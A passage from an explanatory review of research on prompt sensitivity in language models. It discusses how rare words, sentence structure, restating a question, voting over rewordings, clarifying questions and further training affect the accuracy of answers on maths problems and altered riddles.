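| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70% | 68.70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55% | 71.54% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.49% | 88.75% |

All three models gained about eight points with common words. On questions of everyday common sense, common words raised scores by only about two points.

Some of the gain may come from easier sentences. In the maths problems, the common-word versions had slightly shallower grammatical structures and a reading level about two school grades lower. To check for this in translation, Lu and colleagues compared 144 pairs with equally deep structures. Sentences in common words still led to better translations, scoring 20.82 against 16.04 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. They do not report a matched comparison for maths.

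Two details of the maths results are odd. The researchers say that whenever a model solved the rare-word version of a problem, it also solved the common-word version, whereas other studies find answers changing in both directions. The scores are also low for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, solved 79.60% of a sample of GSM8K problems in the multiple-choice study described earlier. Something unusual in the prompts or the marking may have affected the results.

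### Does reasoning weaken the pull of common text?

Written reasoning helps a great deal with rare tasks but less with rare answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, almost as well as from the first letters (99.9% compared with 100%). The gap between common and rare tasks returned when the tasks were harder, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

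Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. These figures are from 2024, and stronger models may now make too few mistakes on such short tasks to show a difference.

The ciphers also show how a model can fail at something it is able to do, even without misreading the instructions. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) found in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on a version of the task that used numbers, so it had the reasoning skills that the cipher requires. With letters, it made more mistakes as the shift grew longer, which suggests that small slips were adding up. It did better when the answer was a likely piece of text. Its accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, which takes the most steps but is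 the one people use most, so memory was helping too.

### Unfamiliar sentence structure

Word problems can use common words and still have tangled sentences. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, scored the complexity of arithmetic problems with a measure based on a theory of how people process sentences. It has three parts:

- how many people, things, numbers and actions the text introduces;
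- how many of these stand between a word and the word it depends on;
- how many grammatical expectations a reader has to keep open at once.

In their example, "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", the count for the first part is five, and "12" stands between "brushes" and "horses".

On GSM8K, the problems that models got wrong were more complex on average than those they got right. For Qwen-7B, average complexity was 29.01 for wrong answers and 23.86 for right ones, and the other four models showed the same pattern. On MultiArith, whose problems are simpler and more uniform, only one of the five models showed a significant difference.

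This correlation is weaker evidence about the effect of grammar than it seems. The researchers adjusted the second and third parts of the score for length but left the first as a plain count, so most of a score like 29 comes from the number of people, things, numbers and actions. A problem with more of these is longer and often needs more arithmetic steps, which may be what makes it hard, rather than its grammar.

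The rewording experiment is better evidence. The researchers matched each problem a model had failed with a grammatically similar one it had solved, then had Llama-3 8B rewrite the failed problem using the solved problem's structure. On GSM8K, each model then solved between 13% and 32% of the problems it had failed. LLaMA-8B's accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.25%, and Qwen-7B's from 84.53% to 88.86%.

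But the researchers reworded only the problems that a model had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall. Any change of wording will lead a model to solve some problems it had almost solved before. GPT-5-mini's 314 improvements, for example, came from a wording that was no simpler. A fair comparison would also reword the failed problems without simplifying them, and reword the solved ones to see how many the model then got wrong.

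Some rewrites cut details as well as changing the grammar. In one original problem, it is Rachel's birthday, her parents want her to have fun, a circus happens to be in town and the family goes to the ticket booth. In the rewrite, her parents simply take her to the circus on her birthday and buy seven tickets at $44 each. If a model then answers correctly, the cause could be the shorter text or the missing distractions rather than the change in grammar. The researchers checked ten rewrites by hand and judged that all ten kept the meaning, but ten is a small sample of the more than 1,800 answers recovered across four sets of problems.

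### A mathematical account

The explanations so far concern what models have learned. Liu and Chu instead describe how a difference between two prompts travels through a model's layers. Each layer turns the prompt into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and the last hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token.

Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let *y* be one possible next token, such as the letter of the correct option. The effect of the rewording is the change in the logarithm of *y*'s probability:

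change = log *p*(*y* | *h*₁) − log *p*(*y* | *h*₀)

For a function of one variable, a small step from *a* to *x* changes the result by roughly the slope at *a* times (*x* − *a*). This is a first-order Taylor expansion. A hidden state contains many numbers, so there is a slope for each of them, and the list of slopes is called the gradient, *g*. To estimate the change, multiply each slope by the difference in the matching number and add up the results:

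change ≈ *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then sets a limit. Such a sum can never be larger than the length of one list times the length of the other:

|change| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

For example, if the gradient is (0.1, −0.2) and the hidden states differ by (3, 1), the estimated change is 0.1 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. The lengths of these vectors are about 0.224 and 3.162, so the limit, which is their product, is about 0.71, seven times the estimated change. A small limit guarantees that rewording has little effect, but when the limit is large, the effect may be large or small.

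Liu and Chu measured both lengths in eleven small models with up to four billion parameters. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the limit still rose. In an image classifier, however, several stages moved pictures of the same kind closer together. Liu and Chu attribute prompt sensitivity to language models' failure to bring equivalent prompts closer together in this way.

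The comparison with the classifier is not quite fair, because the researchers scaled the classifier's vectors to equal length before measuring distances but don't describe doing the same for the language models. If the models' hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the distances between them will grow even when the prompts are no less similar.

### What the account predicts

The further a rewording moves the hidden state, the more it can change the answer. In most comparisons, typos moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This agrees with Brittlebench, where noise usually did more harm than paraphrase. The likely reason is that typos split familiar words into different tokens. But these paraphrases replaced only one to three words, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a question is rewritten as verse. The paper's main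 text and appendix contradict each other on whether reordering words has more effect than replacing them.

To test cause and effect, the researchers replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway and to 0.73 at three quarters. A difference of 2.49 means a token is about 12 times as likely under one wording as under the other, and a difference of 0.73 means it is about twice as likely. Some reduction was almost certain, since the rest of the calculation starts from the copied state. The experiment confirms that hidden states carry the effect of wording, but it does not explain why equivalent prompts produce different hidden states.

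The account is of limited use for predicting actual errors. The Taylor estimate is reliable only when two hidden states are close together, but the most interesting cases are those where they are far apart. A change in probability also need not change the answer, because an option that falls from 90% to 60% is still the most likely. The average limit did rise with a standard measure of prompt sensitivity within each family of models, but each family had only two or three.

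Some of the measured sensitivity may come from how the prompt sets up the answer rather than from how the model reads the question. Liu and Chu used twelve templates for presenting multiple-choice questions, and in most models the template affected the scores for the next token more than the question did. Some templates end with "Answer:", which prompts the model to give a letter, while others end after the last option, where a model might reasonably begin a sentence.

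A large distance between hidden states is sometimes necessary. "Pens cost £2 for three" and "Pens cost £2 for four" differ by one word, but a model has to distinguish them to work out that 12 pens cost £8 in the first case and £6 in the second. If the hidden state for an altered riddle stays too close to that of the original, the model's answer can't change much. The same inequality therefore describes both kinds of failure, but it doesn't show which distances are right.

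### Which cause fits which wording

The causes differ in what they explain best.

| Wording | Cause that fits best | Cause that fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | Broken tokens, which move the hidden state | Sentence pattern, which a typo usually leaves alone |
| Rare or old words | Rarity of the text | Sentence structure, if only single words change |
| Hard problems told as stories | Sentence structure and extra work | Common answers, since the answer is the same |
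| Altered riddles | Familiar patterns and common answers | Rare wording, since the wording is familiar |
| Salient cues | Common answers to similar questions | Broken tokens, since the spelling is normal |

Verse and dialect can change both vocabulary and sentence structure, so the wrong answers they lead to may have several causes. None of these causes fits errors on questions with false assumptions well, because missing knowledge probably explains more of those errors than wording does.

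The causes are hard to separate in existing tests because they tend to occur together. Rare words often come in complicated sentences, and a misspelt word is both rare and split into unusual tokens. A better experiment would vary one cause at a time, and could use four versions of the pens question that need the same arithmetic.

| | Common words | Rarer words |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | Three pens cost £2. What do twelve pens cost? | Three biros fetch £2. What do twelve biros fetch? |
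| Nested sentence | What do twelve of the pens that cost £2 for three cost? | What do twelve of the biros that fetch £2 for three fetch? |

Accuracy should fall from left to right if rarity is the cause, and from top to bottom if structure is. Using hundreds of newly written problems and running each version several times would keep memory and luck from explaining much of the result. The tester could also ask the model to state the problem before solving it. If the model stated the problem correctly but still answered wrongly, misreading would be a less likely explanation.

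Altered riddles need a different comparison, between one version that keeps the sentence pattern but replaces the people and objects, and another that keeps the people and objects but changes the pattern. The retold puzzles described earlier, which replaced chameleons with football fans, were a partial test of this, but the retelling may also have changed the sentence patterns.

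## Restating the question in plainer terms

A user who gets a wrong answer can ask again in plainer words. "What do twelve of the pens that cost £2 for three cost?" becomes "Three pens cost £2. What do twelve pens cost?" If the model now answers £8, the user has the answer and some evidence that the first wording caused the error. That evidence is weaker if the new version includes part of the solution. "Twelve pens make four sets, at £2 a set. What do they cost?" leaves a single multiplication, so a correct answer is little evidence of how the model read the original.

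### Rules for a fair rewrite

*Same Task, Different Statement* tests restatement under rules that exclude this kind of help. A "legal" rewrite keeps the original's facts, quantities, assumptions, goal and constraints, and accepts the same answers in the same format. The writer must not see the answer, and must not add intermediate results that have to be worked out by solving the problem. The version with four sets breaks this last rule.

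The researchers used three kinds of rewrite, shown here with the pens question.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Lists the smaller questions to settle, without answering them | Pens cost £2 for three. How many sets of three are in twelve pens? What do that many sets cost? |
| Concept Reduction | Removes incidental detail, at three levels that end close to symbols | 3 pens = £2. 12 pens = ? |
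| Typed Reformulation | Presents the task as another kind of reasoning, such as checking or planning | Pens cost £2 for three. What total would be correct on a bill for twelve? |

Software, GPT-4o and human auditors checked the rewrites. On a sample of 240, two people agreed 95% of the time about whether a rewrite was legal.

Eight models then answered 1,064 problems in maths, logic and programming, with the same instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the percentage accuracy for five of the models and the average for all eight.

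| Model | Original | Decomposition | Best version, chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.7 | 63.0 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.4 | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.6 | 60.9 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 | 58.8 | 82.1 |
| Average of all eight | 56.0 | 60.5 | 83.6 |

The paper's text gives a range of 43.7% to 63.6% for the original scores, but its results show 42.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. With the best version of each problem, scores ranged from 80.0% to 86.4%.

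The last column counts a problem as solved if the model got any version right, including the original. In practice, nobody could pick the correct version that way without an answer key. The Decomposition column is a fairer guide, since each problem had only one such rewrite. The average gain there was 4.5 points, but more than half of it came from GPT-4o-mini. The other seven models gained 2.4 points on average. Decomposition corrected wrong answers on 12.2% of problems but also made the model miss 7.7% that it had originally got right.

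### Picking the best of several attempts

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. The chance that three independent tries all fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, so at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time. Counting only the best of the three tries therefore raises the measured success rate from 50% to 87.5%, even if the wording never changes.

To see how much of the gain came from extra attempts, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the original wording several times.

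| What GPT-4o-mini received | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Original, once | 43.7% |
| Original, three times | 50.3% |
| Original, six times | 54.8% |
| Original and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| Original and a fixed set of legal rewrites | 76.0% |

If a model had a 43.7% chance of solving each problem on every try, three tries would have solved 82% of them. Three tries solved only 50.3%, because a model tends to get the same problems right or wrong each time. Extra attempts account for about 11 of the 32 points between the first row and the last, free paraphrases for about 5 more, and the structured rewrites for the remaining 16 or so.

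This control makes luck a poor explanation for the whole gain, but it doesn't rule luck out. Some logic problems have only two possible answers, "valid" and "invalid". A model that guesses "valid" every time it is given the original may guess "invalid" after a drastic rewrite, and one of those guesses has to be right. Repeating the original would never produce the second guess, so the control would miss this kind of luck. The researchers also ran the control on only one model, which had the second-largest gain of the eight.

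Requiring a model to answer every wording correctly can exaggerate failure, as with CatAttack's three sentences. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems but got only 38.2% of them right in every wording. If a model has an independent 95% chance of answering each of 20 wordings correctly, it will get all 20 right only about 36% of the time.

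### Choosing the rewrite in advance

Restating a question is a useful remedy only if the rewrite can be chosen before anyone knows which one works. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, the best kind of rewrite depended on the problem. Decomposition raised accuracy on classification problems by 16.7 points, while Typed Reformulation lowered it by 23.6 points on the same problems. Concept Reduction worked best on problems about explanations and causes.

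The researchers turned these preferences into a fixed rule and tried it on 1,064 new problems. GPT-4o applied the rule and kept the original wording when it had low confidence or the problem was already short and clear. It rewrote 18.7% of the problems, and accuracy on those rose by 11.0 points. When GPT-4o chose rewrites without the rule, accuracy on the problems it rewrote fell by 5.6 points. Random choices raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

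Over the whole set, the rule raised accuracy from 61.7% to 63.8%. The two Llama models accounted for more than half of the gain on rewritten problems, while GPT-5-mini gained only 2.0 points on them. Accuracy rose by half a point overall on maths problems and hardly at all on programming tasks. Quality control may also explain part of the difference from blind rewriting. A filter removed faulty rewrites for both the rule and the random choices, but the paper describes no such filter for blind rewriting.

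### When most answers are already right

Restating a question puts right answers at risk, and a strong model has more of those to lose. Let *p* be the share of questions that a model already gets right, *r* the share of its wrong answers that a rewrite corrects, and *b* the share of its right answers that the rewrite breaks. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pb*

Thakur and colleagues measured how often 32 kinds of rewording corrected wrong answers and how often they spoiled right ones. Putting a problem into symbols corrected 20.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 25.3% of right ones. At those rates, a model that starts at 80% accuracy gains 4.0 points and loses 20.2. The two effects balance only for a model that starts at 44%. The rates are averages over eight fairly small models and three benchmarks, so a stronger model would need its own figures. Still, restating every question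 can lower accuracy even when it corrects many wrong answers, because it can spoil a larger number of right ones.

Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions was the most damaging change, reducing right answers by 48.9%. This seems to contradict the modest gain from Decomposition, but faulty rewrites may explain some of the difference. In one example, about the total thickness of four books, the printed part of the rewrite asks how thick the third book is without giving any measurements, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. If the full rewrite also omitted the measurements, Phi-4 was right. Models did all the checking in this study, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared those checks with human judgement.

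### Making the model state the task

A model can also restate the question itself, as part of its answer. Jo tested this on the car wash question with an instruction called STAR, which makes the model write down the situation, task, action and result before it gives advice. This February 2026 prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 0% to 85%, or 17 of 20 runs. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct runs, but wrote about getting the person there in the three failures. Telling the model facts about the user, including where the car was parked, produced only 6 correct answers in 20.

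A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), put the same STAR instruction into the prompt of a working product, an interview coach whose instructions had grown to more than 60 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the question right in all 100 runs when STAR was used alone in a ten-line prompt. With the long prompt, it was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

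Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons, so the reasoning comes too late to improve the first answer. In one reply, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk.", then worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

That explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also instructed the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30–60 words. Both studies used a single question and only Claude models, and Sonnet 4.6 ran without its reasoning mode. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 with a short prompt that left out STAR, so the newer model may account for some of the 100% result.

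A larger problem is that driving was correct in every run, so a prompt that made the model favour driving would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues found that prompting fixes mostly no longer appear effective on their paired questions, half of which lack the hidden condition. A fair test of STAR would include a question about going to the car wash to buy a gift voucher, where walking is fine.

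The instruction raised the median response time from 4.6 seconds to 7.9, but a prompt that only told the model to act as an expert adviser took nearly as long, at 7.6 seconds.

### Voting over several wordings

Voting means asking the model several versions of a question and taking the most common answer, which requires no answer key. It is much less effective than picking the best attempt. If a model is right half the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, a vote over three independent tries is right 50% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the best of three. At 60% per try the vote is right 65% of the time, and at 40% it is right 35% of the time, because voting favors the model's usual answer even when that answer is a consistent misreading.

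Faghih and colleagues compared a vote over answers to paraphrased questions with a single answer to the original question, for 13 models on four benchmarks. The vote scored more than a point higher in 5 of the 52 comparisons and more than a point lower in 27. GPT-4.1's score fell from 94.4% to 90.9% on one set of maths problems. The original wordings may have had an advantage because they were familiar, as with the competition problems retold as stories.

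Varying the wording seems to help when a system already chooses its answer by a vote among several attempts. In *RM-PoT*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, solve each maths problem 16 times by writing short programs. They either used one rewording for all 16 attempts or divided the attempts among four. Using four rewordings instead of one raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.4% on GSM8K, from 66.0% to 69.1% on algebra problems and from 86.9% to 88.0% on simple arithmetic. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) describes a method favouring answers that stay the same across differently worded versions of a problem. It beat a plain majority vote by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five comparisons.

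These gains are small for methods that, by Thakur and colleagues' estimate, cost 5 to 40 times as much as a single answer. Voting also requires answers that software can match, such as numbers or option letters, so it is awkward to use for essays or advice.

### Rephrasing first, or just repeating

It takes less computation to have the model write a few paraphrases and then answer once with all of them in its context. Faghih and colleagues tried this with seven models on short factual questions that the models could decline to answer. The table shows the results before and after the paraphrases were added, as percentages of all questions.

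| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, which Faghih and colleagues count as an improvement, but for some of the models this is doubtful. GPT-3.5 gave 3 more correct answers per 100 questions, but also 29 more wrong ones. The share of attempted questions it got right fell from 19% to 15%. Paraphrasing mostly made it answer more often. GPT-4o declined to answer more often, and its attempts became slightly more accurate.

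Some of the benefit of rephrasing may come from putting the question in the prompt twice. A model processes text from left to right, so it can't use later words when processing earlier ones. In a second copy, every word comes after the whole question. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repeating the prompt word for word improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none, with models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families. With reasoning switched on, the effect was neutral or slightly positive. Repetition didn't make the answers longer or slower and, unlike rephrasing, it cannot change what the user asked.

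Later results are less uniform. In *PARTREP* (2026), repeating the full prompt raised the average score of a small Qwen model by more than 1.6 points but lowered its score on MMLU. The same paper's comparison of three models shows one small gain and two losses. Even so, any test of rephrasing should include repetition as a control, or a gain from repeating the question will look like a gain from better wording.

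### Asking the user

When a question is unclear, only the user knows which restatement is right. Su and Cardie found that models seldom ask the user without prompting. But instructing a model to ask every time can make the results worse. Li, Wu and Meng tested this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), using questions about financial tables. One question asks for an amount without giving the year, while the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o played the user and was told which figure was wanted. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

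| Qwen2.5-7B | Score | Asked when unclear | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Decides for itself | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| After training to ask | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

When the model could choose whether to ask for clarification, it asked more often about clear questions than about unclear ones. Training corrected this and raised the model's score, but some of the gain came from learning the task. A version trained on worked examples scored 0.581 without asking anything.

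Even the trained model would ask many needless questions. About 16% of the questions in this benchmark are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports a similar drawback. Training raised accuracy on incomplete maths problems from 32.0% to 53.9%, but on a separate test the share of clear tasks that the model answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5% in one version and 50% in another. The simulated users in such tests reply instantly and never lose patience, so the scores don't reflect how much needless questions would delay or annoy a real person.

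### When the restatement is a different question

A restatement can replace an unusual question with a more familiar one. The risk is greatest for altered riddles and other questions whose answers depend on an unusual word. For example, if the altered cowboy riddle has him leave on Monday, a model may change the day back to Friday when restating it, which removes the one detail that matters to the answer.

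*Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, the source of the infertile rabbits example, describes an even clearer case. The prompt stated that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic exercise in moving discs between pegs). The model treated that statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Larger models may be more prone to this. In *When Less is More* (2026), one model compressed a passage into a short numerical code and a second model rebuilt the text from it. Larger compressors more often replaced unusual facts with usual ones, such as turning a white strawberry red. On questions about such altered facts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama compressor scored 83% and a 90-billion-parameter one scored 71%. Compression differs from rephrasing, so this is only an analogy, but a model that restates a question also has to preserve details it would not have predicted.

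Restating an ordinary question can also change its meaning. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a model turned a question about someone's nationality into one about their ethnic background. Accuracy on paraphrased questions fell from 37.0% to 27.4% when the model wrote the paraphrases without knowing the answers. Giving the model the correct answer prevented these changes in meaning, but a chatbot doesn't have the correct answer in advance when someone asks it a real question. *Helping the Helper* (2026) found the same fault when models restated older adults' questions about technology. Some restatements left out an essential part of the problem or added invented details.

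Keeping the original question in the prompt is sensible but doesn't reliably prevent errors. The rabbit and Tower of Hanoi prompts contained the original wording throughout, and errors still occurred. Showing the restatement to the user is safer, because someone who asked about infertile rabbits can easily see that in the new version the rabbits breed.

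## Whether further training removes the weakness

Many of the models that failed on altered riddles or the car wash question already have successors. Whether those successors still go wrong on unusual wording depends on how developers trained them, and "further training" can mean four things:

- building a larger model, with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts);
- training a model to use a reasoning mode;
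- giving a base model general post-training;
- training aimed at wording, in which a model sees the same question in many forms.

Companies usually change several of these between one release and the next, so a better score rarely shows which change helped.

### Learning one answer or losing the habit

A model can learn the answer to one trick question and still have the weakness that made it fail. In 2023 the computer scientist Yejin Choi asked GPT three questions about drying clothes. Ernest Davis tells the story in verse in *Whack-A-Mole*.

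| When | Question | Correct answer | GPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Five shirts dry in the sun in five hours. How long would thirty take? | 5 hours | 30 hours |
| June 2023 | Five items of clothing dry in ten hours. How long would twenty take? | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| August 2023 | A shirt dries in three hours and a pair of trousers in five. How long do two shirts take? | 3 hours | 6 hours |

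In June GPT answered the April question correctly, and in August it answered the June question correctly, but each time it failed a new version by treating the clothes as if they dried one after another. Learning the April answer had not helped with the June question, although little except the numbers had changed. The poem gives only one answer per question, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

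This is out of date, because current models are far stronger than the GPT of 2023. Published reruns of the three questions on current models are hard to find, but the best models now get most short questions of this type right. *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026) gives May 2026 results on 94 questions from a homemade set of 144, for two Claude models (Opus 4.8 and 4.7) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4). *LLM Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes the set as a test of everyday common sense and altered versions of familiar puzzles. In each of the six runs, all with reasoning, the model got 92 or 93 questions right.

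Four of the eight misses were on a question about how many people there are after a stage magician pretends to saw someone in half. The expected answer was one, but two is reasonable if the magician is counted. The other four included GPT-5.4's advice to walk to the car wash and GPT-5.5's advice, at its medium reasoning setting, to wait for a runaway pet rock to come home. At higher settings, GPT-5.5 answered that rocks can't run away.

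These scores are far above the 34.6% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored without reasoning on the altered riddles in the Princeton test, but the two tests used different questions. Some questions in this set, like the one about the car wash, were already well known, so the scores can't show how much of the success comes from having learned particular answers.

### Altered puzzles since 2024

*Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a public collection of famous riddles and thought experiments with small changes, allows a comparison over a longer period. In the altered trolley problem, the five people in the trolley's path are already dead, so pulling the lever would only kill the living person on the other track. In an altered river crossing, a man and a sheep need only one trip because their boat has room for both.

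Another puzzle reverses the Monty Hall problem. In the original, one of three doors hides a car. You choose a door, the host opens another door that has no car, and you can then switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the reversed version, two doors hide cars and one hides a donkey, and the host opens another door to reveal a car. Your first choice hides a car two times out of three, so keeping your door is the better choice.

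Most models explained how to win the donkey. Most also gave needlessly complicated plans for the sheep, and some plans included precautions against the man eating it. By January 2025, cpldcpu reported that models had improved steadily, especially OpenAI's o1 models, whose written reasoning could correct an earlier mistake. Models did better still in later informal reruns, although some strong models still failed about half of the puzzles with reasoning off. Results for models released in late 2026 are hard to find.

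The puzzles have been online since May 2024, so newer models' training data may include them, along with discussions of the right answers. A gain on them is therefore weaker evidence than the same gain on unpublished puzzles. Some of the puzzles also lack a clear answer, as cpldcpu acknowledges for one about a surprise hanging.

### Later answers to the car wash question

GPT-5.2 wrongly recommended walking to the car wash in all ten of Wunderlich's runs in February 2026. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, it recommended driving, as did four of the other five models. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* reworded the question and put the car wash a five-minute walk away. GPT-5.4 recommended walking, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended driving. Each model answered only once, and GPT-5.4 has also failed the usual version, so the new wording may not have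 caused its mistake.

Publicity may explain some of the better answers. Jo reports that the original post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, and that a programmer later published a test for the question. In another poll by Opper, a model justified its vote for driving partly by pointing out that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test. Its reply contained numbered references, so it had probably found the test through a web search. A model that can search the web can pick up a published answer without further training.

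Between March and May 2026, chorrocks put a similar question to consumer chatbots and found no clear overall improvement. In May, 21 of 51 answers failed, compared with 13 of 38 earlier. Seven of the May failures came from ten runs of models from three companies new to the test. Without those runs, the failure rate was 34% in both periods.

Some chatbots improved between tests and others got worse. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, after DeepSeek updated it. Mistral's chatbot answered correctly in two of its three modes in March but in none in May, when it was running a newer model. These changes are weak evidence about training because chorrocks asked only once per setting. In Wunderlich's trial, 15 of the 53 models gave different answers from one run to the next.

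### Larger models

Brittlebench attributed less of the variance to wording for its two commercial models than for most of its open-weight models, but the two groups differ in much more than size. Comparisons within one family of models are more useful, but their results conflict.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, cites a 2024 result by Bowen Cao and others on Meta's Llama 2. The 70-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than the 7-billion one, but its scores varied slightly more between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.156 compared with 0.133. The larger model's scores on its best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

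In Sadrieh's own experiments with newer models, answers to the same question varied several times as much in models with about one billion parameters as in models with eight billion. Part of this difference may come from the training method, because Sadrieh retrained all the parameters of the small models but, to save computing power, trained only a small set of added weights in the large ones.

On the car wash question, chorrocks found that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly with and without reasoning, while the larger Qwen3.6-Plus answered incorrectly in all three of its modes. Each mode was run only once, so the difference may be chance, but greater size did not guarantee a right answer.

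### Reasoning on and off

In May 2026 chorrocks put the car wash question to GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, all four recommended walking. With it on, all except GPT-5.4 recommended driving. The four wrong answers given with reasoning off were identical word for word, so they probably had a common source and are weaker evidence than four independent failures.

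GPT-5.2 also gave the right answer with reasoning off in Microsoft Copilot, where the prompt included an instruction not to search and to use only its own reasoning. That instruction may have led to a more careful answer, or the different software around the model may have changed the answer.

A model that controls how much it reasons can stop too early. In automatic mode, xAI's Grok 4.3 reasoned for two seconds and wrongly recommended walking. It gave the right answer after four seconds in fast mode and after 23 seconds in expert mode.

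*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) proposes that when written reasoning doesn't help, the model may have settled on its answer before writing any steps and then written steps that support it. The paper tested whether an open-weight model would repeat a pattern first seen in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car wash question. The written reasoning was often sound and sometimes mentioned where the car was parked, but the final answer did not reflect it. The evidence from the model's internal activity is preliminary.

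Comparisons of results with reasoning on and off are hard to find for models released in late 2026. Those available suggest that reasoning corrects many of these mistakes, but not reliably in every model.

### What ordinary instruction training does

Post-training raised scores greatly in *The LALA Benchmark*, but the base models could answer almost nothing, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of wording. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) measured scores with several wordings before and after training.

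The researchers trained four base models, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Llama3.2-1B and Llama3.1-8B, whose names end with their parameter counts in billions. They used 48 sets of questions for training and tested the models on 11 sets that involved other kinds of task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each set came with several templates, which are human-written ways of phrasing the task. For example, a question about why someone couldn't see a cinema screen could be phrased as a request for the most plausible cause, or as a request for help from a writer who is hesitating between two options.

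In ordinary instruction training, the model saw only one template per set. The table compares the models before and after this training. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is the difference between the scores of the best and worst templates.

| Model | Average before | Gap before | Average after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.093 | 0.193 | 0.514 | 0.310 |
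| Qwen3-8B | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.634 | 0.337 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.479 | 0.419 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.639 | 0.211 |

The gap between wordings grew in three models, mainly because they had scored close to zero on every wording before training. Only Qwen3-8B could already do many of the tasks, so it gives the fairest comparison, and its gap shrank by a quarter. A result from one model is weak evidence, and Sadrieh and Štefánik cite earlier work in which instruction training raised average scores but left sensitivity to wording largely unchanged.

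### Training on many wordings

The obvious way to make a model less sensitive is to train it on several wordings of every question. A model learns from a batch of examples at a time. After each batch, software calculates how to change every parameter to reduce the errors. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared three ways of filling the batches:

- "All shuffled" mixes questions and templates at random.
- "One at a time" puts different questions in the same template in a batch, then repeats those questions in the other templates.
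- "All in one batch" puts a few questions in a batch, each in every template.

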